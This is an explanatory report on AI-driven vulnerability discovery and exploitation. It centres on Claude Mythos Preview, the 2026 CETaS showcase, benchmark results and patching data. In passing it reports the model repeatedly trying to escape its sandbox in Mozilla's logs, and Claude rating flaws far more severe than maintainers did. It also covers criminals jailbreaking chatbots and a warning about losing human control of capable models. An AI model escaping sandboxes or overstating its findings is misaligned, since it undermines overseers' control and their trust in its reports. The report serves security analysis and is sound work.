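# The optimistic view of AI hacking at the 2026 CETaS showcase

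## What was said at the CETaS showcase, and by whom?

The CETaS showcase is the annual London conference of the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence. The May 2026 conference opened with a discussion of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American AI company Anthropic that can find flaws in software and break in through them by itself. Three speakers' remarks are on record. Alexander (Sacha) Babuta, the director of CETaS, talked about how the model could help defenders. Ben Collier, a senior lecturer at the University of Edinburgh, said that criminals had so far gained little from AI. Adam Beaumont, interim director of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), described how a model had carried out an entire attack on a simulated company network.

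All of this comes from one trade-press article, Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking*. No programme, recording or second report of the session has been found, and the article does not give the day or venue. The article is short, quotes only one sentence from Babuta and includes nothing from the audience. It calls the opening a discussion but Collier's part a presentation, so it is unclear whether the three shared a stage or answered one another. The words "optimistic" and "pessimistic" are the reporter's and do not appear in any of the quoted remarks.

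The Turing Institute launched CETaS in June 2022 to inform British security policy through research on new technology, according to techUK's *The Alan Turing Institute launches the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security* (2022). Its staff include former policymakers as well as researchers and technologists. In a job advertisement from the summer of 2026, the Institute listed among the centre's tasks advising the national security community on how to use AI, assessing threats and opportunities from abroad, and shaping policy. CETaS published a report on 30 April, at most a few weeks before the showcase. The report covered 15 emerging approaches to building AI and urged the government both to set up secure environments for testing advanced systems and to speed up adoption, according to Horton's *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race* (2026). Because CETaS works on the uses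 of AI as well as its dangers, it would have been odd for its director to speak only about the dangers.

### Claude Mythos Preview and four basic terms

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The company also set up Project Glasswing, which Washington University in St. Louis described in an explainer as a group of major finance and technology companies using Mythos to strengthen their defences. In a test with the Firefox browser, Mythos produced working break-ins 181 times, compared with two for its predecessor. CERT-EU, the European Union's cyber security service, repeated this comparison in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*.

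By May this was an obvious subject for a British security conference. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, records that within days of the announcement, officials from the Bank of England, the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre had begun urgent talks about the risk to banks. CyberScoop reported that AISI had tested the model that same month and called it a "step up" from Anthropic's earlier ones.

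Describing what Mythos can do requires four terms from computer security, which an invented example can explain. Suppose a hundred clinics use the same online booking software. A patient who logs in sees a web address ending in a patient number, and anyone who changes that number sees another patient's record, because the programmers forgot to make the software check who is asking. The missing check is a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software, or in how it is set up, that an attacker could use. As long as the software's maker doesn't know about the flaw, no fix exists, and security people call it a zero-day. A thief who writes a program to try every number and save the records has made an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause damage. When the maker learns of the flaw and releases an update that adds the missing check, that update is a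 patch. It protects only the clinics that install it, so if eighty do so in the first week, the thief's program still works on the other twenty.

Mythos stood out because it could do the thief's part of this story, finding a flaw that nobody had noticed and then writing the exploit, without a person guiding each step. Babuta's remarks were about finding flaws, which the maker of the booking software would also want done.

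### Babuta on defence

Babuta, who opened the conference, credited Mythos with major improvements in mathematics, software engineering, cyber security and the automated detection of vulnerabilities. He said companies can use models like it to "rapidly discover vulnerabilities in their own systems and patch them", and so strengthen digital security "for everyone". Computer Weekly fairly described this outlook as optimistic.

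The argument behind the sentence is familiar in computer security. Most large programs contain undiscovered flaws because finding them takes skilled people a long time. A model that makes the search quick and cheap lets the owner of the code look before an intruder does. If the maker of the booking software runs such a model over its code in May and sends out a patch in June, a thief who gets an equally good model in July will find that hole closed at every clinic that has installed the update. Defenders need to search first, and releasing a model early to them alone is a way to arrange that.

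How much this helps "everyone" depends on which companies search for flaws. A clinic that has bought its booking software can review its settings but usually cannot rewrite the program, so if it finds the missing check, it has to tell the maker and wait. The wider benefit comes mostly from firms whose software many others run, including several of the large technology companies in Project Glasswing. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos, so for the ordinary company in May 2026, Babuta's advice was about tools it might soon have.

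Babuta also said only that companies "can" find and patch their flaws. The article gives no example of a company that had done so, and no figure for how many flaws were patched. That is not a serious fault in an opening address, but it means the session's most optimistic remark, as reported, had the least evidence to support it.

### Collier on criminals

Collier presented a study of what people on cyber crime forums had said about AI between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the end of 2025. The same work is behind *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026). He was probably on the programme because the study was part of CETaS's own research. His university page, *Ben Collier*, lists a 2026 report for CETaS with a similar title, *From Cybercrime to Vibercrime?*, and Digital Watch's *Cybercrime communities face skills gap despite rise of AI tools* names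 CETaS as the study's publisher.

Collier's first finding was that "dark AI", the chatbots that sellers on these forums advertise as made for crime, caused some excitement when it appeared but has made little impact since. The sellers say they have built their own language model, or have heavily retrained and jailbroken an existing one. Jailbreaking means getting a model past its guardrails, the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests.

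Forum members were more interested in ordinary commercial tools, including ChatGPT and Claude, and the researchers found many aspiring criminals trying them and reporting back enthusiastically. Reading further into those conversations, the researchers found that most of these people lacked the basic technical skill to use the tools effectively for crime. They did use them for "vibe coding", which means describing software to an AI in everyday language and paying little attention to the code it produces, both for hobby projects and for the logistics of running a criminal operation.

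"Most of the coding involved in cyber crime isn't hacking," Collier said, and compared the rest to the administration and basic engineering of any small start-up. A group that sells stolen card numbers, for instance, needs a shop page, a customer list and a way to track payments. A chatbot will help with all of that, since nothing in the request looks harmful. Collier concluded that many of these people do not need to jailbreak Claude to get real use out of it.

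That last remark fits poorly with the optimistic headline. It is good news that unskilled criminals do not become hackers by typing questions into a chatbot, but guardrails have no reason to stop the kind of help they do get. Collier's own summary, in the University of Edinburgh press release *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals, study finds*, was "don't panic yet", which leaves open the possibility that concern will be warranted later. In the same release, he said the immediate danger came from companies and members of the public adopting poorly secured AI systems, which criminals could then attack "with little effort or skill". Computer Weekly did not print this warning, so Collier seems more optimistic in its article than in the release. He may have left the warning out in London, or the reporter may have omitted it.

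The forum posts in the study run only to the end of 2025, and Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. Collier's findings cover how criminals used the chatbots and coding assistants of the preceding three years. Although the findings came up in a session about Mythos, they don't include any observations of people using it or a model of similar strength.

### Beaumont on the models

Beaumont came to AISI from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, where he was chief AI officer. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* interpreted his appointment as a sign that the institute would concentrate on national security. His official government biography, *Interim Director*, mentions his work on speeding up responsible AI adoption as well as his work on threats.

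Beaumont told the showcase that AISI had recently watched a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. The attack ran from reconnaissance, or working out what machines are on the network, to control of the whole network. AISI estimated that a skilled professional would need 20 hours for it. He said that no model had completed it before and that the institute had tested a second model within weeks. He names neither model in his quoted remarks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), published on 26 May, reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had both completed a 32-step, 20-hour attack matching this description, so the second model was very likely OpenAI's.

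Beaumont stressed that this was different from a chatbot that answers questions about hacking. "It was a system that hacked," he said. He then raised a separate worry, that nobody yet fully knows how to make sure such systems act as people intend, or how to guarantee meaningful human control over them as they grow more capable. A model that does something its own operator never asked for is a different problem from a criminal pointing an obedient model at a hospital, and preventing criminal misuse would not solve it. Neither Babuta nor Collier mentions this problem in the remarks that Computer Weekly printed.

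The article introduces Beaumont as the speaker for the pessimistic view, which it defines as the belief that AI tools will become usable for sophisticated attacks as they evolve. But Beaumont reported that this had already happened, although on a practice network. He did not sound despairing. He called the demonstration an "honest starting point" that government, industry and researchers could build on, so that they base decisions on evidence of what the systems do. But he also said that "the uncertainty is real and the discomfort is appropriate". That is not an optimistic statement, so the headline's "cyber experts" cannot include him.

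### Three claims about different things

Babuta, Collier and Beaumont addressed different questions, although the headline suggests that the speakers weighed up a single one and reached a hopeful answer. Babuta described what defenders can do with a strong model, Collier what a particular group of criminals had done with weaker ones, and Beaumont what the strongest models can do when set a task in a laboratory. All three claims can be true. A model may be able to take over a practice network even though most forum members could not set it up to do so, and a software company may use the same model to clean up its own code.

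For the same reason, evidence for one of the claims does little to support or refute the others. Beaumont's test could be sound even if the people who wrote the hundred million forum posts are no more skilled than Collier found, and neither the test nor the posts show whether companies will install their patches.

The claims are connected by the question of who has access to AI systems that can hack. Collier described skill as the barrier, because people using the tools he studied still had to understand what to do with the help they got. A system that "hacked", in Beaumont's sense, supplies much of that skill. If people like those on the forums could obtain such a system with its guardrails removed, their lack of training would protect the public much less than it did up to 2025. Babuta's argument has the same weakness, since defenders keep their advantage only while they have the better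 model or have already closed the holes that a new one would find. In May 2026, Anthropic's restrictions were limiting access to one model, Mythos. None of the printed remarks addresses how long such restrictions could last or what other developers might release in the meantime.

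## What could Claude Mythos Preview do?

Optimists and alarmists based their views of Claude Mythos Preview on the same three documents, which Anthropic published in April 2026: an announcement, a technical write-up and a system card, which is a developer's long report on a model's tests and risks. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), contains the most widely repeated claim. Anthropic said it had used the model for a few weeks and found thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, in every major operating system and every major web browser. It also said that AI could now outdo "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws.

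### Finding a flaw, proving it and exploiting it

Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, and much of the later argument about Mythos came from treating them as one. Proving that the flaw is real comes between the two. In the clinic example, a tester who spotted the missing check could do this by opening another patient's record on a test machine. Security people call this a proof of concept.

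An exploit for the booking software takes a few minutes to write, but one for a browser or an operating system can take an expert weeks, because the makers have added layers of defence so that a single bug doesn't give an attacker control of the machine. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that a proof of concept shows only that someone can trigger the bug. An attacker may still be unable to do any harm with it.

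AI models could already find flaws before April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found serious ones "almost everywhere we looked". But Opus 4.6 almost always failed when it had to build an exploit by itself, whereas Mythos often succeeded.

### Thousands of flaws, and one in OpenBSD

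Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine, asked Mythos in a short paragraph to find a vulnerability, and left it to read the code, run the program and test its guesses. They assigned each copy of the model a different file, starting with the files Mythos had rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then judged whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention.

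The best-known result is a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and often used to run firewalls. An attacker could use the flaw to crash any affected machine remotely, but not to break into it. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for a total of under $20,000, and the runs produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn against quoting that figure alone, since nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

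Outsiders could not check the claim of "thousands" of flaws in April, because software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of them and Anthropic was keeping the details of the rest secret until they were fixed. It published digital fingerprints of some of its reports so that it could later prove it had them. Hired experts had reviewed 198 reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Anthropic extrapolated from this to more than a thousand critical flaws, but it had sent its most severe candidates to the reviewers first, so the 198 may not be typical of the rest. The total was an estimate, but a reasonable one, because most of the flaws that the write-up describes are errors in handling memory, which standard tools can confirm automatically.

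### The Firefox test

The comparison of 181 exploits with two comes from a narrow test. Opus 4.6 had found crashes in the part of Firefox 147 that runs code from web pages, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had fixed them in the next version. According to the system card, Anthropic sorted the crashes into 50 categories and gave the model five attempts starting from each, or 250 in all. To succeed, the model had to run its own code and copy a secret to another folder. Mythos's 181 successes would be 72% of the 250 attempts, and it gained partial control another 29 times. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

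Anthropic supplied these flaws, so Mythos did not have to find them. The test also left out Firefox's sandbox, which keeps code from a web page away from the rest of the computer, so none of the 181 exploits would by itself have taken over an ordinary user's machine. Almost all of them relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos still beat the older models, and over both versions of the test it could use four flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.6. The test therefore measured whether a model can pick the most promising of many crashes and turn it into control of the program, and Mythos was far better at this than the older models.

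Without the head start, Mythos still outperformed Opus 4.6. Anthropic regularly runs its models against about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash they can cause on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 got no higher than the third step, which it reached once. Mythos reached the top step, full control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets. It also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, and wrote an exploit that gave an attacker anywhere on the internet complete control of a server running a common file-sharing service. No human helped after the first request. An outside company had got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

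Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos for an exploit overnight and had a working one the next morning. Collier found that lack of skill held forum criminals back. Anthropic's engineers are hardly typical beginners, but they got an exploit without needing security skills.

Mythos had limits too. It scanned the Linux kernel, the core of the system on most of the world's servers, several thousand times, but the kernel's layered defences stopped it from turning any of the flaws it found there into a break-in from outside. It did write exploits that let someone already logged in to a Linux machine take full control of it. In outside tests that Anthropic summarises in the system card, Mythos failed to find any new way out of a properly configured and up-to-date sandbox.

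### What Mozilla found

Mozilla was the most prominent outside user to publish figures. On 21 April it announced, in *The zero-days are numbered*, that Firefox 150 contained fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos had found. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer who has elsewhere called Mythos marketing hype, described this as "an extraordinary number" in a blog post, *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026).

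Mozilla's earlier work with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes, compared with 271 with Mythos. It is unclear how much of this twelvefold increase came from the better model, because Mozilla's engineers had in the meantime built their own system for running models over the code, testing the results and discarding duplicates. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits both the models and this system.

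Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that normal use of the browser, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw. Mozilla bases the rating on how the program crashes and doesn't usually build an exploit to check. An attacker would generally need to combine several flaws to compromise Firefox. The engineers also saw in their logs that the model kept trying to escape the sandbox by a route that an earlier redesign had closed. The 271 flaws are therefore good evidence of the model's ability to find flaws, but little evidence of how well it can exploit them. Mozilla thought Mythos was as capable as the best human researchers, but had not seen it find any flaw that an elite human couldn't have found.

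### Oversold, or real but not unique?

Critics made two similar-sounding complaints about Mythos that have nearly opposite consequences. The first was that Anthropic had oversold the model. If so, both attackers and the defenders Babuta spoke about stood to gain less from it than the alarm implied. The second was that Mythos's abilities were real, but other models could do much the same. If so, keeping Mythos from the public protected people less than it appeared to, and criminals might already have had something comparable. Much of the evidence people cited for overselling actually supports the second, more worrying complaint.

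On 11 June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It reached different conclusions about finding flaws and about exploiting them.

The most widely cited critique came from AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small, cheap models the pieces of code that contained the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws. Most of the models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. All eight spotted the FreeBSD flaw. Only one fully explained the OpenBSD flaw, and another labeled the code secure.

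This is weaker evidence than it looks. Fort had already picked the right few lines out of an entire operating system, which is a large part of the work. A model that called every piece of code vulnerable would also have got a perfect score on FreeBSD. After a reader raised this problem, Fort gave six of the models the repaired code, three times each. One model correctly reported no flaw every time, while three reported a flaw every time. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester (someone whose job is to break into systems to test them), describes a test closer to Anthropic's method. Semgrep, another security company, gave models including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the right files and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None found either flaw.

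Still, the critique has some merit. AISLE reported that its own system found three more vulnerabilities in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished there, so Mythos was not the only system that could find them. Epoch took the small models' results as some evidence that AI was already good at finding flaws, and noted that many defenders can search at once. Fort largely conceded the point on exploits. The small models only described how an attack might work, and Fort thought Mythos's real advantage was probably in the inventive engineering needed to build one.

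Sceptics also often cited curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received the results of a Mythos scan on 6 May and described them on the blog page *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). The scan reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg's team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability and judged three to be false alarms and one an ordinary bug. He concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing", but added that this was only one body of code and that Mythos might do better on others.

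But curl was an unusually hard target. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months. Epoch AI inferred that those tools had found everything Mythos would have found, which seems too strong. Later in the same release cycle, Stenberg had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting to be announced, a record for the project. Some may have been reported before the scan, but it is hard to believe that only one flaw remained when Mythos scanned the code. A single scan may have missed others. Stenberg was not arguing that AI is harmless. "All modern AI models are good at this now," the same page says, and it advises every project to scan its code before attackers do.

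### GPT-5.5 and the harder tests

GPT-5.5, a publicly available OpenAI model, was the best evidence that Mythos was not alone in its hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulated attack on a company in two of ten runs, compared with three of ten for Mythos, and did better than Mythos on some shorter exercises.

Epoch AI gave two reasons why such comparisons misled people. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic's partners received in April was much stronger. Also, both models scored near the maximum on several older tests, which left little room for a difference to show. Anthropic ran 35 challenges from one of these tests, Cybench, and Mythos solved all of them on every attempt.

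Two harder tests appeared within weeks, and Cheng and colleagues published Mythos's results on both:

- ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, with a security barrier switched on. Mythos achieved the highest grade, running code of its own choosing, on 21 of them. The only other model to reach it did so on two, with the help of proprietary tools.
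- ExploitGym uses 898 known flaws in a wider range of software, with defences switched off and a two-hour limit. Mythos built a working exploit from the intended flaw in 157 cases, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

Anthropic ran its own models on both tests, but the makers of ExploitBench checked the results. One of them, Seunghyun Lee, read Mythos's attempts and compared the model to a "fairly competent" browser security researcher, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*. Lee also said Mythos reproduced a vulnerability that human researchers had failed to reproduce for more than a year.

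Epoch combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit building, into a single index. It put the April version of Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of one to five. The ranges overlap slightly, so the index alone does not show how far apart the two models were. Together, though, the index and ExploitBench strongly support Epoch's conclusion that Mythos was clearly a large advance in building exploits and much better at it than GPT-5.5.

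Epoch was less sure about Mythos's gains in finding flaws. It counted the serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 notable organisations, and the total was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million of free use of Mythos to the companies and projects searching their code, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending. Epoch thought Mythos had improved more clearly at avoiding false alarms and judging which flaws matter, which saves human reviewers time.

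A test by the security company XBOW was somewhat more favourable to Mythos. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Mythos missed 42% fewer known flaws in web applications than Opus 4.6 under the same conditions, and 55% fewer when both models could read the source code. GPT-5.5 came closer to Mythos. Because Mythos was expensive to run, spending the same money on a longer GPT-5.5 run was often better. XBOW sells automated security testing, AISLE sells flaw-finding and Anthropic sells Mythos, so each company's conclusion favoured its own product.

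This evidence suggests that the leap Anthropic reported was real. Mythos was very good at finding flaws, but it had close rivals, some of them open to anyone. In the spring of 2026 it had a real lead in building exploits, which is the more dangerous skill. That lead was unlikely to last. Carlini and colleagues say they never trained Mythos specifically to hack, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, which every major developer is pursuing. On 22 May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models of this strength would be widely available within six to twelve months.

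Mythos Preview is no longer the leading model. On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5, which was modestly better at hacking. It followed this with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic says match or exceed Mythos 5 on its security tests. The results above therefore show what a leading model could do in April and May 2026, and understate what the best models can do now.

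## Can defenders fix flaws faster than attackers use them?

For Babuta's advice to make anyone safer, five things have to happen before an attacker finds the same flaw:

1. The owner of the software gets access to a capable model. That depends on the model's developer and sometimes on a government, and AI does nothing to speed it up.
2. The owner finds the flaw. This takes the code and money for computing, and AI has sped it up more than any other step. Several early users told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.
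3. Someone confirms that the flaw is real and judges how serious it is. Models can discard many of their own false alarms, but owners usually still want an expert to check, and experts are scarce.
4. A programmer writes a patch and makes sure it breaks nothing else. AI can draft the patch, and many members of Project Glasswing use Mythos for this, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).
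5. Users install the patch. They need staff to test it and often have to switch off a machine that people depend on. AI has helped least here.

A patch also gives attackers a clue to the flaw it fixes. Anyone can compare the old version with the new one, see what the maker changed, and attack users who haven't updated. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises an argument by computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents can now turn such clues into working exploits. If he is right, makers have to release patches faster than before.

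### An example with invented numbers

The earlier example of booking software with a missing check, used by a hundred clinics, can also illustrate timing, though all the numbers here are invented. The maker needs 30 days to confirm the flaw and patch it, and a typical clinic takes another 60 days to install the patch. Without AI, the maker would find the flaw on day 100 and a thief would find it on day 150. A thief who instead studies the patch needs 30 days to build an exploit from it. An AI model cuts the search to five days and the work on the patch to one.

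| Who has the model | Maker finds the flaw | Maker releases the patch | Thieves have an exploit | Typical clinic installs the patch | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Day 100 | Day 130 | Day 150 | Day 190 | 40 |
| Only the maker | Day 5 | Day 35 | Day 65 | Day 95 | 30 |
| The maker at once, thieves from day 35 | Day 5 | Day 35 | Day 36 | Day 95 | 59 |
| The same, but clinics install within a week | Day 5 | Day 35 | Day 36 | Day 42 | 6 |
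| Only thieves | Day 100 | Day 130 | Day 5 | Day 190 | 185 |

If only the maker has the model, it finds the flaw 95 days sooner, but the clinic's exposure falls by only ten days. When thieves learn of the flaw from the patch, the date of discovery doesn't affect the length of exposure. Exposure is the time the clinic takes to install the patch minus the time thieves take to turn it into an exploit, or 60 − 30 = 30 days. Once thieves have the model too, exposure rises to 60 − 1 = 59 days, which is longer than before anyone had AI. Installing the patch quickly reduces it to six days.

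The last row best supports Babuta's advice. If thieves have the model and the maker doesn't search, the clinic is exposed for 185 days, and for most of that time nobody on its side knows about the flaw. Searching early prevents this, but it does much less to reduce exposure in the weeks after the patch comes out, unless the maker runs the software on its own servers and can update every clinic at once.

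### How quickly attackers and users react

The best-known figures on attackers' speed come from the website Zero Day Clock. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a briefing from the American think tank IAPS, cites them to show that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. These averages leave out flaws that nobody exploited. The latest one may also be too low. If the site sorts flaws by the date of disclosure, its average for spring 2026 could include only flaws that were exploited almost immediately, because the slower cases had not happened yet. This could not explain all of such a large fall, but the 20-hour average doesn't measure how long a typical user has to fix a flaw.

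Users are much slower to install patches. IAPS cites a 2024 survey of 150 organisations with industrial equipment, in which only 15% installed them at least once a month. In most sectors, organisations patched quarterly or less often. Nearly half blamed a lack of staff or expertise, and about as many worried about stopping their operations.

Users also have more fixes to install. Palo Alto Networks, which makes firewalls, put more than five times the usual number of patches into one release in the spring. In late October, Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) reported 167 fixes in a single version of Firefox, and the same site listed an update for Apple's macOS with almost 300. The work for users grows more slowly than the number of fixes, since one update can carry hundreds of them.

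Much software also contains other people's code, so a patch has to go through several organizations or people before it protects users. Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices, that would let an attacker set up a convincing fake of a bank's website. wolfSSL's maintainers have released a fix, but a device stays vulnerable until its manufacturer includes the fix in an update and the owner installs it. Sometimes a fix doesn't even reach a project's own users. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses fixes that developers had added to a project's main code but not to a released version.

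### Project Glasswing after seven months

Glasswing was the largest attempt to put Babuta's argument into practice. It began with about 50 organisations. Besides the $100 million of free model use, Anthropic gave $4 million to groups working on open-source security. On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including power, water and health organisations and many suppliers of software that others rely on.

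In the first month, most members found hundreds of serious flaws each, and together they found more than 10,000. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic didn't publish how many of the 10,000 the members had fixed. Outsiders can't count the fixes either, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco patch their own products quietly, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out. The missing count is unfortunate because Babuta was talking about companies repairing their own software.

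Some indirect signs suggest that it worked. According to Anthropic, Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before, and customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool built on a weaker public model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic explained that these companies were fixing their own code, while open-source projects usually depend on volunteers.

The open-source figures are public. Anthropic itself scans open-source software and reports the flaws it finds to the people who maintain each project. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the early totals to a security mailing list in May, and Anthropic (2026) last updated the figures on 2 November.

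| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The number of reported flaws without a patch tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500, even though the share with a patch doubled. Some of these are not real flaws, since 3,225 of the reports went straight to maintainers without an outside check. Security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they checked. Anthropic says this human review is the step that limits the pace.

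In May, Anthropic reasonably explained the low number of patches by noting that maintainers customarily have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time was still left. By November, the 90 days had passed for all of the first 1,596 reports. Even if all 629 patches belonged to that batch, maintainers had fixed fewer than 40% of it after more than five months. Anthropic also said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can only cover flaws already patched, which at that point were 75 out of 530. Anthropic may have missed some patches released without an announcement, but it would have to have missed a great many to raise the share of flaws fixed substantially.

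Critics made the record look even worse than it was. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, counted only 217 fixes, 15 of them since September. KIberblick traced that count to the findings marked "fixed" in a detailed list from Anthropic. Anthropic's total of 629 includes every patch it knows of. That total was 421 in September, as VulnCheck's own researcher recorded in Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Maintainers had therefore patched about 208 more flaws in two months, while Anthropic's models added nearly 12,000 possible flaws to the list.

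Garrity made a stronger criticism of the severity ratings. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The reviewers Anthropic hired in April had agreed with Claude far more often. Maintainers know how people use their software, so their lower figure is probably the better guide, although some may play down flaws in their own work.

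He also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The number is small, but it means other people were finding the same flaws while the reports waited for review, and attackers could have done so too. As of November, VulnCheck knew of only two attacks on the 442 publicly recorded flaws that it credits to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But the count would also be low if patches had arrived in time, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

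### Firefox and the British government

Mozilla kept up much better. According to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Opus 4.6 had taken two weeks to find 14 flaws that Mozilla rated high-severity, almost a fifth as many as Mozilla had fixed in all of 2025. In April, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, including the 271 that Mythos found.

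Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, say that Mozilla has released new versions on a faster schedule since September, so fixes reach users sooner. The drop from 271 fixes in April to 167 in October doesn't show whether the supply of flaws was running down, or whether it was doing so fast enough, because Mozilla had changed how it counts. It now publishes a separate notice for each memory flaw it finds itself, where it used to group them.

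Firefox is close to the ideal case for fast patching because Mozilla owns the code, pays engineers to fix it and can send updates directly to users. In April, Mozilla wrote that defenders finally had a chance to win "decisively". Schneier agreed in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, provided defenders can write patches and get them to users quickly. He was less impressed by Glasswing as a whole. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he objected that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without the details.

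In a British government test with more ordinary organisations, teams from nine public bodies met weekly for a month to scan their published code with frontier models, with help from AISI and the NCSC. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports that the teams spent £13,000 on model use and produced 407 findings. That is about £32 per finding, excluding the salaries of the people who checked them.

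One of the flaws was in the automatic system that builds and releases a major digital service. An outsider could post a comment on a proposed change to the code, and the system would run part of the comment as a command. An attacker might have stolen passwords or altered the software this way. The system's protection against strangers covered proposed changes but not comments on them.

Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*, wrote that the government had "discovered and patched hundreds of vulnerabilities". The government said only that departments had fixed all the critical weaknesses and had patched critical and high-risk ones that they judged exploitable. It gave no total for fixes, and some of the 407 vulnerabilities were already known and had other protections. The report warns that "finding isn't the same as fixing".

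Even so, this is the best public evidence for what Babuta said. The teams were not large software companies, they spent little, and they fixed the worst flaws before finding any sign that someone had used them. They also owned the code and the services running it, so they didn't have to wait for thousands of customers to install the fixes. The government planned to extend the work to more departments and to unpublished code.

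### The case that AI favours defence

The success of Mozilla and the British teams fits the general argument that AI should help defenders more than attackers. A company has the source code of its own products, which an attacker often lacks, and models find more flaws when they can read it, as XBOW's tests of Mythos showed. The company can also look for mistakes before it releases a program, which avoids having to send users a patch. And it can test its systems openly and as often as it likes. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes one such test, in which AISI staff spent two weeks using models to look for faulty settings in their own research platform.

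Feil (2026), in *Keep calm. Hack on*, repeated an old hacker saying that "offense takes skill, defense takes money". By that logic, AI should favour defence, because it costs money and replaces skill. But Feil, who runs Synacktiv, a French company that breaks into clients' systems to test them, didn't treat the argument as settled. He thought the gain would go mainly to rich organisations that already have skilled people, and asked why even the major AI companies still make basic security mistakes.

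The argument also overlooks that AI that replaces skill helps anyone who lacked it, including criminals. An intruder may need only one serious flaw, so a defender has to deal with all of them. The owner's advantages are real, but only owners who can act on what they find benefit from them.

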